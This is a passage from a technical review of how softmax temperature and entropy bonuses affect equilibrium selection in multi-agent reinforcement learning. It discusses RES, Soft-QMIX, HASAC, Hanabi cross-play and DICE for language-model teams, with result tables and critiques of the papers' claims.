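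Unlike the log-sum-exp, this average contains no entropy bonus. RES uses τ = 20, which makes it close to a plain average when the values in the set differ by only a few points. Pan and colleagues prove that the average over the small set approaches the full softmax as the temperature falls, but their error bound is loose at τ = 20. With three agents, five actions each and a gap of 10 between the best joint action and the best one outside the set, the bound is still 98.5% of its largest possible value.

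In practice the small set did better than the full softmax, probably because the agents try joint actions near the greedy one more often during training, which makes the value estimates for those actions more accurate. It was also faster than the full softmax, with a training run taking 5.2 hours with RES, 10.7 with the full softmax and 4.8 with QMIX. Over five runs per task, RES outperformed all the other methods on three of four simulated tasks and matched the best on the fourth. It also won more often than QMIX on all four StarCraft maps tested.

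Temperature had little effect on these results. Performance in the predator task stayed competitive over a wide range of the temperatures tested (τ = 2 to τ = 2,000), but the strength of the penalty needed careful tuning. Removing the penalty made learning unstable, while removing the softmax only slowed it. These gains come from more accurate value estimates. They do not show which equilibrium a temperature selects, because RES uses the temperature only in the backup, not to randomise the agents' actions.

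### Soft-QMIX: ranking actions before randomising

In QMIX with entropy bonuses, agents that draw their actions independently cannot match the joint softmax for most of the joint value functions QMIX can represent. The logarithm of their joint probability is a sum with one term per agent, so the joint value must also be such a sum for the two policies to be equal.

Soft-QMIX avoids this problem by separating the order of the actions from their probabilities. QMIX's individual values rank each agent's actions. A second network stretches or compresses those values without changing their order, and is trained so that the adjusted values add up to roughly the joint value. During training, agents sample actions from the softmax of the adjusted values. After training, they choose their top-ranked action.

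On the table with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, Chen and colleagues compared three methods after 10,000 steps:

| Method | Probability of A | Estimated value of AA | Estimated value of BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-QMIX | 1.00 | 8 | −28 |
| FOP | 0.21 | 8 | 0 |
| QMIX | near 0 | −8.5 | 0.2 |

FOP is an earlier maximum-entropy method that also combines individual policies. It learned every payoff correctly, yet its agents chose A least often. Their probabilities match the logit equilibrium at τ ≈ 8.4, so accurate joint values alone do not prevent relative overgeneralisation. Soft-QMIX made large errors on the pairs it rarely played, but ranked the best pair first.

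Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the best independent policies. This version finds the exact best fit to the joint softmax among all independent policies at every step. The practical algorithm replaces this search with a squared-error fit, and they acknowledge that the assumption linking the two may not hold in practice.

Their clearest test of temperature used three versions of a task in which agents have to spread out over landmarks without colliding. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over five runs of 10 million steps.

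| Map | QMIX | Soft-QMIX, τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −171.7 ± 3.8 | −173.7 ± 3.0 | −170.8 ± 3.1 | −168.7 ± 4.6 |
| Medium | −138.4 ± 2.9 | −139.0 ± 2.0 | −137.4 ± 3.3 | −134.9 ± 1.8 |
| Simple | −111.9 ± 1.6 | −116.2 ± 2.7 | −114.4 ± 2.0 | −111.4 ± 0.9 |

Rewards rose with temperature on every map, and at τ = 0.1 Soft-QMIX did worse than QMIX on all three. At τ = 1 it did better, but its lead on the hard map was smaller than either method's standard deviation. Chen and colleagues call the improvement on the harder maps significant, but five runs are too few to establish that on the hard map.

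On six scenarios from SMACv2, a benchmark of StarCraft battles, Soft-QMIX raised win rates by 5% to 24% over the other methods. Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that entropy contributed little to this gain. Adding softmax sampling and entropy bonuses to QMIX changed its win rates on three maps from 0.68, 0.68 and 0.41 to 0.73, 0.67 and 0.40. Adding the order-preserving network raised them to 0.74, 0.70 and 0.48, and the full method reached 0.76, 0.72 and 0.51. With three runs per map, only the change on the third map is clearly larger than the noise.

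### HASAC and its convergence proof

*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents the HASAC algorithm. A central network learns the joint soft Q-function for a shared objective that includes every agent's entropy bonus. The agents then update their policies one at a time in random order. Each agent averages the Q-values over the other agents' actions, using the new policies of agents that have already updated and the old policies of the rest, and then moves its policy to the softmax of these averages.

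Each agent picks its best policy given the others, so no update can lower the shared objective. The paper uses this to prove that, with exact updates and finitely many actions, the policies converge to logit equilibria (QRE). Unlike the proof for FOP, this one does not require the optimal joint policy to split into independent policies.

The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the agents reach. HASAC learns joint values but averages them before choosing actions, so it can still suffer from relative overgeneralisation. In the table with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, exact HASAC updates that start from uniform policies end with A as the least likely action at every temperature.

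The paper's claim that a single round of updates finds the independent policies closest to the joint softmax is too strong. At τ = 1 in the same table, one round from uniform policies gives an objective of about 0.27, while always playing A gives 8. The convergence result still holds, because it requires only that each update improves the objective.

The paper's test game shows a case where exploration does help. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and they share a reward of 5 if they match on A, 10 on B and 20 on C. Both start by playing A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. Two standard policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, settled on A, while HASAC reached C. HASAC's result depended on the temperature, which was tested at 1, 5, 10 and 15. If it was too low, the agents stayed at a worse equilibrium, and if it was too high, they played almost at random.

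The two tables differ in which action does best against a random partner. If every mismatch has the same penalty, C has the highest average payoff in HASAC's game, so randomness pushes agents towards the best equilibrium. In the other table, A has the lowest average payoff, so randomness pushes agents away from it. Raising the temperature therefore helps a team escape a bad equilibrium only when the actions in the best equilibrium also do well against partners who explore.

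HASAC had the best result on 31 of 35 tasks from six benchmarks, which include simulated robots, football and StarCraft. It had the highest median win rate on five of eight StarCraft maps, including one tie. Its largest lead was on a map with five units against six, where it won 90% of games and HAPPO, the next best, won 77.5%. On a robot task, it also did better than a version with deterministic policies and added noise.

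These scores cannot show that HASAC reached a better equilibrium, although the paper often attributes them to one. Nobody knows the equilibria of a StarCraft battle, and a higher score can just as well come from faster learning or better use of stored data. The ranking also depends on the test. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on SMACv2, HASAC did poorly in all six scenarios.

### When exploration reduces cooperation

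Weng and Lee (2026) report the opposite effect of temperature in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their 900 agents sit on a 30 × 30 grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours at every step. Two cooperators each get 1, and two defectors each get 0. A lone defector gets 1 + D and a lone cooperator gets −D, where D ranges from 0.10 to 0.40. The agents' interests conflict, so the experiment tests cooperation rather than teamwork.

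All the agents share one Q-network, whose only inputs are an agent's own last action and those of its four neighbours. The agents choose actions by softmax, but the network's target uses the hard maximum, so the method is softmax exploration and not soft Q-learning.

The temperature τ falls linearly over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee describe each schedule by B, the average temperature over its first half. They then switch off learning, set τ to 0.1, measure how often agents cooperate over 5,000 steps, and average the results over 30 runs.

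Cooperation fell steadily as B rose. At D = 0.25 it was relatively high up to B = 0.2 and then fell to a low level. The largest D at which more than 55% of actions were cooperative also fell as B rose. The pattern persisted with larger grids, bigger networks, other discount factors and other optimisers. On a small-world network, which has some long-range links, cooperation was low at every B.

Weng and Lee blame the shared network. The same five inputs can mean stable cooperation at one stage of training and random exploration at another, and the network has to give one answer for both. In line with this, the estimated values of cooperation and defection moved closer together as B rose. Two changes to the design tested the explanation:

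- **Extra inputs.** Telling the network both the current temperature and how far training had progressed largely removed the decline. Either signal alone helped only in part of the range, and with the temperature alone, cooperation at high B fell below the original level.
- **Ten separate networks.** Splitting the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, weakened the link between B and the threshold. But these agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15% to define a threshold at all.

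The first result is good evidence that missing information matters. The second is weaker evidence, because cooperation can't fall as far in a design that rarely produces it.

They also conclude that a simple shift of equilibrium cannot explain the decline, because the payoffs are fixed. This does not follow, since temperature alone can move, create or remove equilibria in a fixed game. In a single round, the payoff for defecting is exactly D higher than for cooperating, whatever the neighbours do. So cooperation can be the better choice only through its effect on the neighbours' later actions, and neighbours who act more randomly respond less to it. A learner that correctly values its actions at a high temperature may therefore learn to defect, and the population may stay there when the temperature falls, as the hunters in the stag hunt did.

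Some details make the two explanations hard to separate. Schedules with the same B can end at different temperatures. Weng and Lee also repeated the measurement with supposedly greedy agents, but they set τ to 1, which makes agents more random than τ = 0.1 under their softmax formula. The value gap also cannot have been zero where cooperation was low, because a softmax agent cooperates half the time when the values are equal.

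Geng and colleagues found that exploration promoted cooperation when the agents' actions also changed the environment, so the direction of the effect depends on the game. A useful next test would be to train agents at one constant temperature from both cooperative and defecting starts. If both starts led to defection, the equilibrium would have changed. If only one did, both equilibria would still exist, and the temperature schedule would determine which one the agents reached.

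### Hanabi agents that have never met

Pairing agents from separate training runs shows more directly which equilibrium they have reached. Agents from two runs can score equally well with their own partners (self-play) but fail when paired with each other (cross-play) because they have learned different conventions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used this test to study the entropy bonus.

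Their simplest example has two agents with a shared payoff:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Teams do best when their agents all choose action 1 or all choose action 2. These two actions are equivalent, so separately trained teams may settle on different ones, and agents from such teams get −2 when paired. Action 3 always gives a reward of 1, and choosing it favours neither of the other two. Forkel and colleagues call a policy symmetry-equivariant if relabelling equivalent actions or observations leaves it unchanged.

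Forkel and colleagues found that somewhere between τ = 1.0 and τ = 1.2, training stopped breaking the symmetry. The logit equations give a threshold of about 1.10. At that temperature, each agent plays action 3 with probability 0.45 and the other two with 0.27 each, for an average reward of 0.70. If each agent switches to always playing its most likely action, the reward rises to 1. The researchers call this step greedification and apply it after every training run. It keeps the convention selected at a high temperature and recovers the reward lost to random play.

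Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative game has a temperature above which exact policy-gradient learning reaches the same symmetry-equivariant policy from any starting point. This extends the earlier uniqueness result to games with hidden information and several steps. The proof covers infinitely small updates to a table of probabilities. A previous version also covered noisy updates, but they withdrew that part after finding an error.

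Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. The table shows scores after greedification for independent PPO, in which each agent runs an ordinary policy-gradient method. There were four runs per setting, except with five players, where there were five runs.

| Players | Low τ | Self-play | Cross-play | Higher τ | Self-play | Cross-play |
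|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player result beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from a method designed specifically for playing with new partners. Agents trained at different temperatures also played well together if both temperatures were high and similar.

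Among these experiments, Hanabi gives the best evidence that temperature changes which equilibrium agents reach. Self-play scores hardly changed, so the agents did not simply learn the game better. Greedification removed the randomness from play in both settings, so the remaining explanation is a change in conventions. The scores do not prove that only one equilibrium remained, since several compatible equilibria would produce the same scores.

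### Where a high temperature fails to find the good convention

Forkel and colleagues show the limits of the approach with a small communication game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can send Bob one of two meaningless signals, reveal the animal to him, which reduces the reward by 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for a reward of 1.

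Two teams with opposite signal codes score 10 in self-play and −10 in cross-play. If Alice instead reveals the animal to Bob, they need no code and score 7, and agents trained at τ between 8.1 and 8.5 learned to do this. When revealing takes 8 points off the score, a correct guess still leaves 2. But at temperatures high enough to prevent arbitrary codes, Bob guesses wrong too often for revealing to be worthwhile, so Alice ends the game for 1 point. This is another case of relative overgeneralisation, and making the trained policies greedy cannot undo it.

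The same problem occurs in the card game Yokai, where self-play and cross-play scores matched only at temperatures so high that the agents learned almost nothing useful.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues trained Yokai agents with Other-Play, which randomly relabels equivalent actions and observations during training. This directly prevents arbitrary conventions, but the designer has to know the symmetries. With Other-Play, τ = 0.05 did better than τ = 0.01 for all three network types tested.

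They also asked whether pairing runs of the same program is a fair test, since real partners would come from different programs. They built 22 variants, trained eight runs of each and kept the 11 variants that played well enough. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants. These similar scores support using separate runs as stand-ins for separate developers, although only for Other-Play in Yokai.

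The theorem of Forkel and colleagues does not apply to soft Q-learning in games with several steps. Their learning rule adds an entropy bonus at the current decision but leaves future bonuses out of the action values, so its target is an agent quantal response equilibrium. They show what can happen when future bonuses are included, using a version of the three-action game in which a reward of 2 leads to another round where each agent picks among ten actions that all give zero reward.

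In the extra round, the team can earn an entropy bonus of up to 2τ log 10, or about 4.6τ. The agents can reach that round only by matching on action 1 or 2, so the incentive to break the symmetry grows with the temperature. HASAC maximises an objective with this kind of entropy bonus. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty to a uniform reference would remove the incentive, as in the two-door example.

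### Teams of language models

In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a unique equilibrium to teams of large language models. They note that such teams often do no better than one strong model that generates several answers and keeps the best, and they attribute this partly to competing conventions. One model may follow a plan for dividing the work while another expects a debate, and small changes in the prompts can switch the team from one pattern to the other.

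The solution is an entropy-regularised equilibrium in which the temperature can differ between agents and states. This equilibrium is provably unique if the regularisation is strong enough to outweigh the agents' influence on one another. If further smoothness assumptions also hold, each update shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor.

In the matching game, the logit equilibrium is unique whenever τ₁τ₂ is at least 0.25. One agent can therefore play at τ = 0.2, well below the threshold of 0.5 for a shared temperature, if its partner plays at 1.25 or above, so a team could have one member act decisively while another stays flexible.

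Even when the equilibrium is unique, the agents match only half the time. Entropy removes competing conventions but does not break the tie between two equally good ones, so a useful convention has to come from some asymmetry, such as different roles or a reference policy that favours one option.

Xie and colleagues built two versions of DICE. DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged and learns to choose from a limited set of prompt adjustments. DICE-FT adjusts a small share of the models' parameters. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC was on average 4.3 percentage points more accurate than other methods that control prompts, and DICE-FT was 8.5 points more accurate than other fine-tuning methods.

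Xie and colleagues say that their uniqueness condition can be too strict for large language models, and they use it mainly as a guide to design. The accuracy gains are therefore evidence that the training methods work, but not that the teams have a single equilibrium. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separately trained teams, as in Hanabi, would test for a single equilibrium more directly.
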